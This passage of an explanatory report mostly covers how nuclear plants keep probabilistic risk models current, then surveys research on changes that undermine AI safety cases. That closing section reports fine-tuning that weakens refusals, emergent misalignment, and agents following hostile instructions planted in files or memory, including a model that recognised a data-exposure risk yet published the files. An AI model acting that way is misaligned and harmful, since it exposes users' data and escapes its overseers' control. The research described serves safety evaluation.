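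Most American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so two cycles come to three or four years. The deadline in the first row applies only to the review. eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* requires the owner to review changes to the plant, its operating practices and relevant experience within that time. An owner whose review finds nothing that matters has complied without updating the model. NRC staff have blurred the difference between reviewing and updating. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control* (2024), a voluntary guide for inspectors, includes an example in which the rule requires the updates themselves within two outages. The 2026 procedure repeats the example with wording closer to the rule.

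The duty is stricter for owners who use the PRA to calculate completion times. Their technical specifications require them to follow NEI 06-09-A, an industry document. Besides updating the PRA periodically, they must evaluate how proposed plant changes would affect it. If anyone finds an error that significantly affects the calculated completion times, the owner must correct it as soon as practicable, without waiting for the next scheduled update.

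The two documents in the last row of the table also support the other programmes. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200) describes one approach that the agency's staff accept for deciding whether a PRA is good enough for regulatory use. It refers owners to the PRA standard from the engineering societies ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). Section 1-5 of the standard, on configuration control, requires the PRA to match the real plant closely enough "to support the applications for which it is being used". The current version of the guide, from December 2020, endorses the standard's 2009 edition. The NRC's 2026 procedure still quotes the 2009 text, although ANS describes a substantial revision in 2022 and a lightly edited edition in 2024.

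The quoted phrase largely explains why the duty depends on the programme. An outdated reliability figure for the backup pump may do no harm in a study of how often to test an unrelated valve, but a lot of harm in a calculation of how long train A can stay out of service. An owner who has adopted none of the four programmes may still use a PRA for maintenance assessments. The main constraint is then the industry guideline, under which the PRA should "reasonably" reflect the plant.

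Newer licences directly require the holder to keep the PRA current. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, for example, operate under combined licences, which cover both construction and operation. Under 10 CFR 50.71(h), the holder of a combined licence must have a Level 1 and a Level 2 PRA by the date scheduled for first loading fuel, then maintain the PRA and upgrade it every four years until the plant closes permanently. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating modes in the standards that the NRC had endorsed a year earlier. By the time the holder applies to renew the licence, the PRA must cover all initiating events and operating modes. For plants licensed under Part 53, eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (10 CFR 53.450) requires maintenance at least every five years, but lets the owner use another systematic risk evaluation instead of a PRA.

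The NRC has only recently begun routine checks on whether owners do this work. It confirms that a PRA matches the plant when it approves a programme, but it previously had no follow-up inspection. The NRC (2026) told inspectors, in the version of the maintenance procedure that took effect in May 2026, to examine PRA configuration control more closely in two of their cases each year at most sites. The September version removed this number and let inspectors choose cases based on what had changed at the plant.

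### Practice in other countries

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) works from the general principle that "PSA should reflect the current design and operation of the facility or site," as quoted in its *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024). ONR takes this to mean that the owner should maintain a living PRA, updated periodically as necessary, which is very close to the definition in the IAEA's 1999 report. The ONR document advises inspectors and creates no legal requirements for owners, but the site licence legally requires periodic reviews of the safety case, and those reviews include updating the PRA.

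"As necessary" allows widely different update intervals. *Experiences gained from a Living PSA workshop* (Nyman, Hellström and Olofsson, 2014) describes a 2013 meeting in Stockholm where regulators, owners and consultants compared their practices. Updating every four to six years was common. In many countries, owners updated the PRA only for the periodic safety review, every eight to ten years, which Nyman and colleagues took as a sign that neither the plants nor the regulators used it much. Most participants thought two to four years would be right, and the American limit of two refuelling cycles falls within that range. They also judged the IAEA report too old and too general, and wanted a new one.

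South Africa's Koeberg power station must re-issue its PRA at least every ten years, and sooner if the combined effect on the results of changes not yet in the model exceeds a numerical threshold for significance. Its owner, Eskom, sets out this rule in *PSA Updating and Maintenance* (2021), a procedure that implements a requirement of the national regulator.

### From a plant change to a new model of record

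Suppose the owner of the invented plant refits the control room and moves the backup pump's start switch to a building across the site. An operator now has to reach the switch in time, which raises the probability that the backup is unavailable from 0.1 to 0.5. The pump itself has not changed, so its test records will look as good as before.

The PRA group first has to hear about the switch. At Koeberg the group screens every plant modification and temporary alteration, and every change to operating procedures and severe accident guidelines. Every six months it also reviews condition reports, in which staff record problems at the plant. *Second PRA Configuration Control Public Workshop* (Torres, 2022) lists what the NRC wanted to see when it prepared visits to American plants, including design changes, emergency and normal operating procedures, experience from the plant and the rest of the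 industry, and failure records and hours out of service for the 50 components that matter most to risk. The switch should appear in these records both as a modification and as a new emergency instruction. NRC inspectors also ask whether the modification process includes a sign-off by the PRA group or whether engineers just tell their colleagues.

Next, an analyst screens the change, which only means deciding whether it could affect any item on a checklist. Eskom's checklist includes fault trees, event trees, failure data, initiating event frequencies, common cause failures, human error probabilities and success criteria. The switch could affect these items because it alters what an operator must do and how long it takes. The analyst therefore raises a change notice, which goes into a database with enough detail for another analyst to reproduce the evaluation. An inspector can later look up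 a sample of old modifications in the database. If an important one is missing, either nobody told the PRA group or the screening went wrong.

Owners do not usually issue a new model for every notice, so someone has to judge the combined effect of the pending ones. At Koeberg, the station must update and re-issue the PRA once the pending notices' combined effect is expected to change the CDF by 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or the frequency of a large early release by 10⁻⁷. The manager may re-issue it sooner. The moved switch would pass the CDF threshold alone, since it raises the invented plant's CDF from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

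Smaller changes need more care because their effects multiply. Suppose one pending change raises the backup's unavailability from 0.1 to 0.15 and another raises that of each train from 0.01 to 0.012. Evaluated separately, they add 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ to the CDF, for a total just under the threshold. Evaluated together, they raise the CDF to 2.16 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the threshold. An analyst who only adds up the individual effects would miss this. The threshold is also absolute, so an increase that would double the invented plant's CDF would be a change of only 2 per cent for a plant at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

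For each new version, the analysts revise the models and list every change in the model documents. Anyone whose document takes inputs from another PRA document must also check that document for changes. The analysts then rerun the whole model. Recalculating the old list of cut sets with new probabilities is quicker but risky, because PRA software normally discards cut sets below a cut-off frequency, and some of those may have become important.

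Koeberg's analysts then check whether the results make physical sense. For each plant state, they review at least ten of the largest cut sets and at least ten with frequencies of 10⁻⁸ per year or less. The second group is included because an error that makes a serious accident look negligible would place it there. The analysts also list the components and operator actions that most influence the results and discuss asymmetries in the modelling, such as the one in the earlier steam generator example.

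After approval, the new version becomes the model of record. Eskom stores it with all its documentation for the lifetime of the station, and reports any significant change in the results to an internal review committee and the regulator. A plant may also keep a working model that includes changes waiting for the next release. NRC inspectors accept that a recent modification may appear only in the working model.

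Once the new version of the model is ready, staff must update the risk monitor to match it and review decisions that relied on the old version. Eskom's examples of what to review are the list of important components, the risk matrix for maintenance, the study behind the technical specifications and the programme of pipe inspections. Eskom added this review of active applications to Koeberg's procedure in 2013 and most of the examples in 2021.

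### Bringing in new failure data

A new version usually takes in new failure data as well. A single plant's record is short, so analysts combine it with what they believed before, using Bayes' theorem. For failures on demand, such as a pump that does not start, they often describe their earlier belief by a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. These act roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes, and the mean is a/(a + b). If the equipment then fails k times in n demands, the updated distribution has parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

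(a + k) / (a + b + n).

An analyst with no useful earlier information can start from the Jeffreys prior, in which a and b are both 0.5. If trains A and B have failed twice in 200 starts between them, the estimate for one train is (0.5 + 2)/(1 + 200) = 0.0124, compared with a raw ratio of 0.01. The method matters most for equipment that has never failed. After 200 starts without a failure, the raw ratio is zero, which implies that the trains never fail. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/201, or about 0.0025.

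Industry data can supply a more informative prior. Suppose similar pumps elsewhere suggest a failure probability of 0.005, and the analysts give this the weight of 300 demands, so that a = 1.5 and b = 298.5. The same two failures now give an estimate of 3.5/500 = 0.007. Using 0.007 instead of 0.0124 for each train reduces the invented plant's CDF to about a third, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Two competent analysts could get these two figures from the same plant record, so the PRA's documentation has to include the prior and the reasons for it.

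The failure count also depends on judgement. If the analysts decide that one of the two failures was an artefact of the test and drop it, the Jeffreys estimate falls from 0.0124 to 0.0075 and the CDF falls to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Even with both failures included, the estimate is uncertain, with 90 per cent of the updated distribution's probability lying between about 0.003 and 0.027.

The formula treats all 200 starts as evidence about the same equipment. If the owner has since replaced the pumps with another make, the analyst must decide how much weight, if any, to give the old pumps' starts. New data can also miss the effects of a change. For example, if routine tests of the backup pump began with an operator already at the new switch, they wouldn't show whether the operator could get there in an emergency.

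### Maintenance, upgrades and peer review

American practice divides changes to a PRA into maintenance and upgrades. Maintenance updates the model using its existing methods, while an upgrade changes its methods, scope or capability. Part 53 makes the same distinction. Its examples of maintenance are updates that reflect plant modifications, new procedures and performance data, and its examples of an upgrade are a wider scope or new methods.

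Unlike routine maintenance, an upgrade calls for a peer review, in which PRA specialists from outside the plant's team compare the work with the standard. The size of a change's effect on the results does not determine whether it is an upgrade or maintenance. The invented plant's CDF rose tenfold when its new backup pump took its cooling from train A, but adding that dependency to the fault tree would count as maintenance because an analyst could do it with ordinary methods. A new technique for estimating operator errors might hardly change the CDF and still count as an upgrade.

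Some changes are hard to classify as maintenance or an upgrade. NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* (2020) notes that the revised guide endorsed an industry process for distinguishing the two, along with requirements for methods not previously used in a PRA. According to an online record of the agency's positions at Sandia National Laboratories, the NRC also defined both terms in the guide's glossary, although the 2009 standard already had definitions. The owner makes the initial classification and has an obvious reason to prefer the cheaper one. NRC inspectors therefore check that the plant has classified its changes properly and that every upgrade has been reviewed. They also look for unresolved findings from earlier reviews.

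An owner who wants to use 10 CFR 50.69 must have the PRA peer reviewed and send the NRC the results. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the agency's staff can then focus on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns, and do less in-depth checking. This saves effort, but the NRC may well miss the same mistakes that the peer reviewers did.

It is uncertain how well such reviews work. Nyman and colleagues report that the strengths and weaknesses of different review methods were unknown or unstudied. Most guidance dealt with reviewing an entire PRA, which takes a large team from several disciplines. There was little advice on reviewing an update, such as whether to check only the plant changes and new data or also the old assumptions around them. For the moved switch, a reviewer who looked only at the revised human error probability could confirm the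 calculation without asking whether the same operator has another job to do at that moment.

### Working from a stale model

If the switch moves shortly after a release, the model of record may be out of date for years. The table compares the outdated model's results with the correct ones for the invented plant.

| | Model of record (backup at 0.1) | Actual plant (backup at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline CDF, per year | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
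| CDF with train A out, per year | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ICDP for 72 hours without train A | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Time to reach an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ | 88 hours | 18 hours |
| Time to reach an ICDP of 10⁻⁵ | 37 days | 7 days |

The baseline CDF rises by only 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, because core damage still requires both trains to fail as well. With train A disassembled, the plant depends much more on the backup, and the CDF in that configuration rises by 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a hundred times the baseline increase. If a crew that trusts the model of record did the 72-hour job every month for three years, the work would add about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of core damage, while the plant's records would show 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

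In a real plant, the change in the baseline would be even easier to miss. Suppose other accidents that don't involve these three water sources contribute another 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The total CDF then rises 19 per cent, from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which a busy PRA group might leave for the next release. The table's figures for the 72-hour job stay the same, because the other accidents cancel out when the analyst subtracts the baseline.

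A trigger based on the baseline CDF can therefore miss changes that matter for maintenance. If moving the switch had raised the backup's unavailability only to 0.19, the baseline would have risen by 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, just below Koeberg's threshold for a new release. But 72 hours without train A would add 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, reaching 10⁻⁶ after 47 hours. It makes sense for an owner who uses completion times to test pending changes against the plant's common maintenance configurations as well as the baseline.

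Correcting the model also changes equipment rankings. One common measure, the risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the CDF would rise if a component were certain to fail. With the other accidents included, train A's value is 5.7 in the old model and 21 in the corrected one. A valve in train A that the owner had placed in the class with lighter rules under 10 CFR 50.69 might no longer belong there, even though train A itself has not changed.

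The owner can deal with all of this before the next model of record. NEI 06-09-A calls for evaluating proposed changes, so an analyst should have seen the new switch in the plans before anyone moved it. The staff could then enter 0.5 for the backup in the risk monitor on the day the new switch goes into service, and the planners would know to finish the work on train A within 18 hours or prepare for the higher risk.

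## How well do nuclear plants keep their risk models current?

The most direct evidence comes from NRC staff visits to eight American plants, reported in June 2023. The staff concluded that the owners kept their PRAs current well enough for the decisions that relied on them. But they found plant changes missing from the models, failure counts that disagreed with industry records, and a PRA whose data had not been updated since 2016. They did not measure how much these problems affected the calculated risk.

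### The eight visits

In January 2021 the NRC set up a working group to address its lack of follow-up inspections. The group drafted guidance for inspectors and tested it at plants whose owners had agreed to take part. *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations* (Zoulis, 2023) reports the results.

All eight plants controlled their own test intervals under a risk-informed programme. Five also calculated completion times from their PRA, four used the lighter equipment rules of 10 CFR 50.69, and four had adopted the fire standard NFPA 805. A team of four NRC specialists usually spent a week on each visit, sometimes at the company offices where the PRA staff worked. The team checked how the staff tracked changes and left the general quality of the PRA to the peer reviewers.

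The written procedures at all eight plants met the intent of the PRA standard's section on configuration control. The plants tracked engineering changes best, because most used a checklist to bring in a PRA engineer whenever a modification might affect the model. But some checklists had no clear link to the part of the PRA that covers flooding inside the plant.

Changes in operations and maintenance, and lessons from other plants, had no such formal trigger. The PRA group learned of them from colleagues, at industry meetings or because its own engineers noticed them. Zoulis describes this tracking as informal at "some" plants in his memo's summary and at "most" in its body, so it is unclear how common informal tracking was. Even an informal system that has worked well for years may fail when the engineer with the right contacts retires.

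The teams also found thin documentation. When staff decided whether a change called for PRA maintenance, a PRA upgrade or no action, they did not clearly check which detailed requirements of the standard the change affected.

### Cases from the visits

One plant had modified a drain so that two auxiliary feedwater pump rooms shared it. Auxiliary feedwater cools the reactor through the steam generators when the normal supply stops. One room holds a steam-driven pump and the other holds motor-driven pumps, partly so that a single fault does not stop them all. After the modification, a major flood in the turbine building could threaten both rooms if the float valves in the motor-driven pumps' drains failed to close. The PRA did not include that valve failure. The owner argued that a flood and a valve failure together were improbable, and that flood analyses do not usually model barrier failures.

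The first argument depends on a calculation. Suppose trains A and B of the invented plant shared such a drain, a flood that also stopped normal cooling occurred once in 1,000 years, and the valve stuck open one time in 100. The plant would then lose both trains 10⁻⁵ times per year. If the backup pump were unavailable a tenth of the time, this would add 10⁻⁶ per year to the CDF and double it.

The owner of a two-reactor site had added two diesel generators for emergency power. An automatic controller connects them to the plant only when both are running, but the PRA assumed that one was enough. One generator can supply the power if an operator overrides the controller and takes several further steps, as the emergency procedures instruct. The PRA included neither an operator's failure to do this nor a failure of the controller.

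For illustration, suppose each engine fails independently 5 per cent of the time and the operator fails to complete the override 10 per cent of the time. In a model without the override, the plant loses this source of power only when both engines fail, which has a probability of 0.0025. The real plant also loses it when exactly one engine fails (0.095) and the operator fails to complete the override (0.1), which adds 0.0095. The total is 0.012, nearly five times the model's figure, without counting controller failures.

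During the same visit, the team found a problem with the failure data. The PRA's data notebook, dated June 2020, listed no failures of the added diesels, while an industry database listed one in the same period. The PRA engineers had collected the notebook's failure data by surveying the engineers responsible for the equipment. The team then checked the plant's original emergency diesels and found two failures listed in the notebook but six in the maintenance records.

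Zoulis does not give the number of starts. If it was 200, the update formula from the previous section gives these estimates:

| Failures counted in 200 starts | Estimate for one diesel | Probability that two diesels both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0124 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.0224 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.0323 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Counting six failures instead of two raises the failure estimate for one diesel by a factor of 2.6, and the probability of losing both by a factor of almost seven. But staff may log a fault under the maintenance rule that does not meet the PRA's definition of a failure, because it would not have stopped the engine from supplying power in an emergency. The owner may have had good reasons to leave out four of the six. The team objected that nobody had written the reasons down.

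A third case involved a valve that the owner had listed as critical, in the suction line of a turbine-driven feedwater pump. The owner had replaced it with an identical one, so under the plant's procedure nobody reviewed the change for its effect on the PRA. The team found that the PRA had no event for the valve failing to close and letting water flow backward, and no documented reason for leaving it out. The replacement did not cause this omission, but a review at that point might have caught it.

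Another owner had last updated its failure data in 2016, using plant records from January 2010 to January 2016 and industry data from a 2010 update. It said it had postponed further updates because its staff were needed to introduce risk-informed completion times and the 10 CFR 50.69 programme, and because new data usually changed the results little. The owner was therefore relying more heavily on the model while postponing its upkeep. Its second reason is also a weak one for not checking, since a run of failures in one important component could change the results more than usual.

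### A known fault that owners did not evaluate

An open-phase condition is the loss of one of the three conductors, called phases, that carry grid power to a plant. The plant's protective equipment may not detect the loss, and motors can then trip or overheat while the supply still appears to be working. The NRC warned owners about this weakness in a 2012 bulletin. The industry's response included equipment that detects the fault and either disconnects the faulty supply automatically or alerts the operators to do so.

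According to *PRA Counterpart Meeting* (Zoulis and Kozak, 2021), NRC inspectors had seen that owners were not evaluating the fault or the new equipment for their PRAs. The risk was too low to justify ordering changes to existing plants, but it could affect maintenance decisions. For example, if a crew takes one grid transformer out of service for a week, all the plant's safety equipment may depend on a single outside power supply.

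The owner of one of the eight plants had never evaluated the open-phase condition for its PRA. The owner with the 2016 data had evaluated it and found that it raised the CDF only slightly. But that owner had not checked how it affected completion times, although its procedures allowed one outside supply to feed several trains at once. As with the moved switch in the invented plant, a small change in the baseline CDF does not rule out a much larger one during maintenance.

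### Limits of the evidence

In all these cases, the owners entered the problems in their corrective action programmes, which plants use to track and fix faults. The NRC later called the cases potential issues because the visits were not inspections and could not produce formal findings or violations.

The eight plants that volunteered are a small and probably favourable sample. NEI helped arrange the visits, and an owner that knew its PRA was badly out of date had little reason to invite the NRC in. All eight plants also had risk-informed programmes, so the visits provide no evidence about owners without such programmes, whose duty to update is weaker. Zoulis does not report how many changes the teams examined, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The inspections of the 1990s did at least produce a count of sites with weak maintenance assessments.

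The staff's overall conclusion is therefore mainly a judgement about procedures. It could hold whether the models are all nearly right or a few are badly wrong in one important place. To find out which is true, someone would have to correct each omission, rerun the PRA and compare the results for the configurations the plant uses.

### When a lag becomes a violation

Every PRA lags slightly behind its plant, so inspectors need to know how much delay is acceptable. The NRC's voluntary guide of January 2024, which the agency calls a "smart sample", gave them extra checks to use during normal inspections, but no extra hours to do them. It advised them to prioritise plants with several risk-informed programmes and models that no inspector had reviewed before.

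Industry specialists had their own worked examples for grading lapses. In the first, a plant makes a change before anyone has evaluated it for the PRA. There is no deficiency if the change is in the tracking log. The lapse is minor if the owner's process failed to ensure an evaluation but safety did not suffer, and more than minor if the missing change adversely affected an area of safety that the NRC monitors.

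In the second example, an update for one hazard, such as fire, accidentally alters another part of the PRA. An owner who finds and corrects the error before using the model has no deficiency. The error is more than minor if somebody has already used the model for a decision and the effect was not negligible. In the third example, failing to log new industry guidance is minor if the guidance could affect the PRA.

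Under the first example, it would be acceptable for the invented plant's model of record to still have the backup's start switch in its old place, as long as the PRA group had logged the move. The second example suggests that this would no longer be acceptable if the crew used the old model to set a completion time for train A.

The NRC's guidance in *Establishment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control Inspection Cross-Regional Panels* (Felts and Franovich, 2024) also gives most weight to how a risk model is used. A lapse counts as a performance deficiency if the owner failed to meet a requirement or its own standard and could reasonably have prevented it. A key test of whether the deficiency is more than minor is whether it made a risk calculation or decision too optimistic, or cast reasonable doubt on the outcome. A panel with members from headquarters and the regions had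 to review every proposed finding so that inspectors in different regions would treat similar cases alike.

For a lapse that passes this test, the analysts calculate a risk deficit:

Risk deficit = actual ICDP − ICDP from the flawed model.

A deficit of 10⁻⁶ or less makes the finding Green, the NRC's lowest grade of safety significance. A larger deficit needs a detailed evaluation. In the example of the moved switch, the flawed model gives 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ for 72 hours without train A, while the correct figure is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The deficit is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, so even one such job would require the detailed evaluation.

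Felts and Franovich expected most findings to be Green. They also allowed an NRC analyst to base that grade on the owner's calculation. This saves work, but the calculation comes from the group whose model was wrong, and the analyst has to judge whether the correction is complete.

### The inspection rules since 2026

Two years of smart samples should have given a better picture than the eight visits. In February 2026 the NRC's executive director cited the completed samples when he proposed adding an "optional" check of PRA configuration control to the maintenance inspection (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). But he did not tell the commissioners how many samples inspectors had completed or what they had found. The panels' records are not public either. A researcher could in principle collect the findings that reached inspection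 reports, because each should include a standard sentence naming the smart sample.

According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the Commission approved the proposals on 25 March. The NRC issued the revised inspection procedure on 1 May and put it into effect on 1 July. The procedure was firmer than King's proposal because it set the number of deeper reviews at two a year for most sites and one for Vogtle 3 and 4. The revision history attributes the new activity to an inspection review required by the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant partly to make the NRC more efficient.

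The NRC dropped this number after only two months. The version of 1 September merely recommends deeper reviews where plant changes or the circumstances of the inspection warrant them. In the revision history, the NRC describes the change as a clarification and cites no results from the two months.

This flexibility is defensible, since a plant that has changed little may not need two reviews a year, while one that has just refitted its control room may need more. But neither the 2016 data nor the unevaluated open-phase fault came from a recent modification, so an inspector who looks only at recent plant changes could miss both.

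Time is also short. The procedure allots at least 65 hours for ten cases at a site with one reactor, or six and a half hours per case. The deeper review has to fit within that time. Four specialists working for a week have about 160 hours in total.

The change to the maintenance procedure was part of a much larger cut in inspections. By King's figures, the new programme reduces routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. This reduction includes savings made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections. In Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety.

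King cites a fall of about 60 per cent in the yearly number of accident precursors since 2000 as evidence of better safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns have also roughly halved. These figures support the view that plants run more reliably, but they are weak evidence that PRAs match the plants, because a plant can run smoothly for years with an outdated model. King also acknowledges the risk that inspectors will miss some hidden problems without large team inspections.

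The restructuring also affects where inspectors would look for outdated models. The smart sample was designed to support nine inspection procedures, and King's plan abolishes five of them, including those for plant modifications and flood protection. Much of their content moves to other procedures, so inspectors would still cover these subjects, but with fewer hours overall.

The Commission also approved a stricter test for classing a finding as more than minor. A finding about safety equipment must now involve an actual effect on the equipment's performance, such as a pump being inoperable or unavailable. Under the 2024 guidance, an overoptimistic risk calculation could be enough. King does not discuss PRA errors under the new test, but an error that left every pump working would probably count as minor. The owner would still have to correct it, but inspectors would not normally record it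 in a public report. Published findings about PRAs could therefore become rarer after 2026 even if the models are no better.

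## Which changes to an AI system can undo its safety case?

Besides the trained model, a safety case for an AI system covers the developer's instructions to the model, the scaffold and tools around it, the safeguards that screen requests and answers, the users and the setting. A change to any of these can make a claim in the safety case false, even if the model stays the same. In recent experiments, some changes had drastic effects and others almost none, and the same change could help one model and harm another.

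The trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification. AI developers keep retraining their models and adding tools, and Lee and colleagues argue that these changes invalidate earlier evidence. They also think a model's safety can't be assessed apart from its surroundings, because prompts, tools and users' ways of working affect its behaviour so strongly.

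An invented example helps to show which claims are at risk. A company runs a coding assistant for its 200 engineers, using a model from an outside supplier. Its safety case makes four claims:

- Inability: the assistant cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, even if someone asks it to.
- Behaviour: it refuses harmful requests and does no damage during ordinary work.
- Safeguards: a filter stops most of the harmful requests that the model would answer.
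- Exposure: only the engineers use it, on test systems without customer data.

| Change | In the invented assistant | Claims most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The company trains the model on its own code | Behaviour |
| New tools or memory | The assistant can read email and keeps notes between sessions | Behaviour, exposure |
| New scaffold or instructions | The company switches to another coding program | Behaviour, inability |
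| More computing at run time | The limit on each task rises twentyfold | Inability |
| Compression | The supplier stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory | Behaviour |
| Altered safeguards | The company retrains the filter | Safeguards |
| Wider access | Customers can use the assistant too | Exposure |
| Supplier update | The supplier replaces the model without telling anyone | Potentially all four |

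### Further training on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. It can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the examples contain nothing harmful. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises a series of experiments with this result. In an early one, a leading model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions, and later work repeated the result on several families of open models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning two models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened their safety, though less than harmful data did.

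Safeguards can degrade in the same way, because many filters are themselves AI models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports this effect in WildGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content. After WildGuard was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the success rate of attacks against it rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent. The increase was 13 percentage points on one set of test prompts but only 3.2 on another.

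Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings, and proposes instead that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples the model represents similarly to harmful ones, and found that training on them degraded safety. Its own experiments train a model on harmless answers to harmless questions it had initially refused, then test whether it also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. A company would be doing something similar if it fine-tuned its assistant to stop refusing legitimate security questions.

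Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model generally gave harmful answers less often as it was trained on three harmless data sets. After training on GSM8K, its rate of harmful answers was well below the starting rate on one safety test but above it on another. An owner who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on which test they chose.

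### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

A model fine-tuned on one narrow task sometimes starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they typically produce it by training a model on insecure code or reckless advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave no misaligned answers before training on risky financial data. Afterwards, 40.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and its score on a separate honesty test had dropped from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

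*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks inside the model for the cause of broad misalignment after narrow training. Over three training runs and 2,100 answers, 27.7 per cent of the judged answers were misaligned, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21.3 to 34.6. When the researchers repeated the training while removing one small group of patterns from the model's internal activity, the rate dropped to zero. When they removed a random group of the same size, it stayed at 27.5 per cent. This is good evidence that broad misalignment depended on those patterns in the model they tested. It does not explain why narrow training has such broad effects, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes as an open question.

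The last of these papers distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, so the usual test, a list of harmful requests, could miss it. The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a question's result from the model's internal activity before the narrow training began. The risk for the invented company is hard to judge. Its code probably contains some security holes, but it is presumably much better on the whole than the researchers' training data, which they choose for its flaws.

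### Tools, memory and scaffolds

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, tested how much a scaffold can affect harm when the model stays the same. They built 212 programming tasks that each contained a danger, such as a software package that secretly sends out passwords when the agent (a model that acts through tools) installs it. Programs checked whether the harm had happened. Each task also had a harmless version, and a task counted towards the safety score only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts, so a model could not look safe just by being incompetent.

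The model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4 per cent of the counted tasks with Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and on 77.0 per cent with OpenAI's Codex. With each scaffold, it completed 96.2 per cent of the harmless twins. The harm rate of another model, Kimi-K3, varied much less, from 36.5 to 43.6 per cent across five scaffolds.

The instructions may be part of the explanation. Codex tells the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let people download internal support files without logging in. Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and that it should pause, but then cited Codex's instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another run with the same scaffold, Kimi-K3 took the instruction to be about finishing tasks, not about overriding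 safety judgements, and stopped.

Feng and colleagues switched off the approval steps in Codex and Claude Code, as well as Codex's built-in sandbox, so their rates do not apply to these products with full protections. Codex was also not the most dangerous scaffold for every model. Qwen3.8-Max caused more harm with Claude Code (33.3 per cent) than with Codex (24.3 per cent).

New tools also expose a model to text written by strangers. For ten of the eleven models, harm was more common when the dangerous instruction came from a file, a search result or a program's output than when it came from the user. The two groups used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it bears on an assistant that has just gained access to email. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested this kind of attack in 128 cases, running each three times. The agent had an ordinary job to do, and one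 of the materials it had to handle contained a hostile instruction. The results for GLM-5.2 were:

| Scaffold | Attack succeeded | Agent finished its job | Attack left lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 54.7% | 95.3% | 18.0% |
| Hermes | 23.8% | 96.8% | 4.0% |
| Nanobot | 12.6% | 92.9% | 18.8% |

Nanobot had the fewest successful attacks but the most lasting changes, such as altered settings or false entries in the agent's memory. The next session then starts from a corrupted state, even though nobody decided to change the system. Warnings did not reliably prevent attacks. With OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a specific danger in 92.2 per cent of runs, and in at least 47 per cent of runs it both identified a danger and carried out the attack.

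Better tools and instructions can both raise an agent's capability and make harm possible. In *ClawsBench* (2026), agents with almost no guidance completed at most 8 per cent of office tasks. With a general prompt and written instructions for the tools, they completed 39 to 63 per cent and took unsafe actions in 7 to 23 per cent of the cases tested for safety. The model with the highest completion rate also tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions.

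Many scaffold changes, however, have little effect on safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models, covering bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Two common scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop came from the test's multiple-choice format, because the scaffold often removed the answer options before passing questions on.

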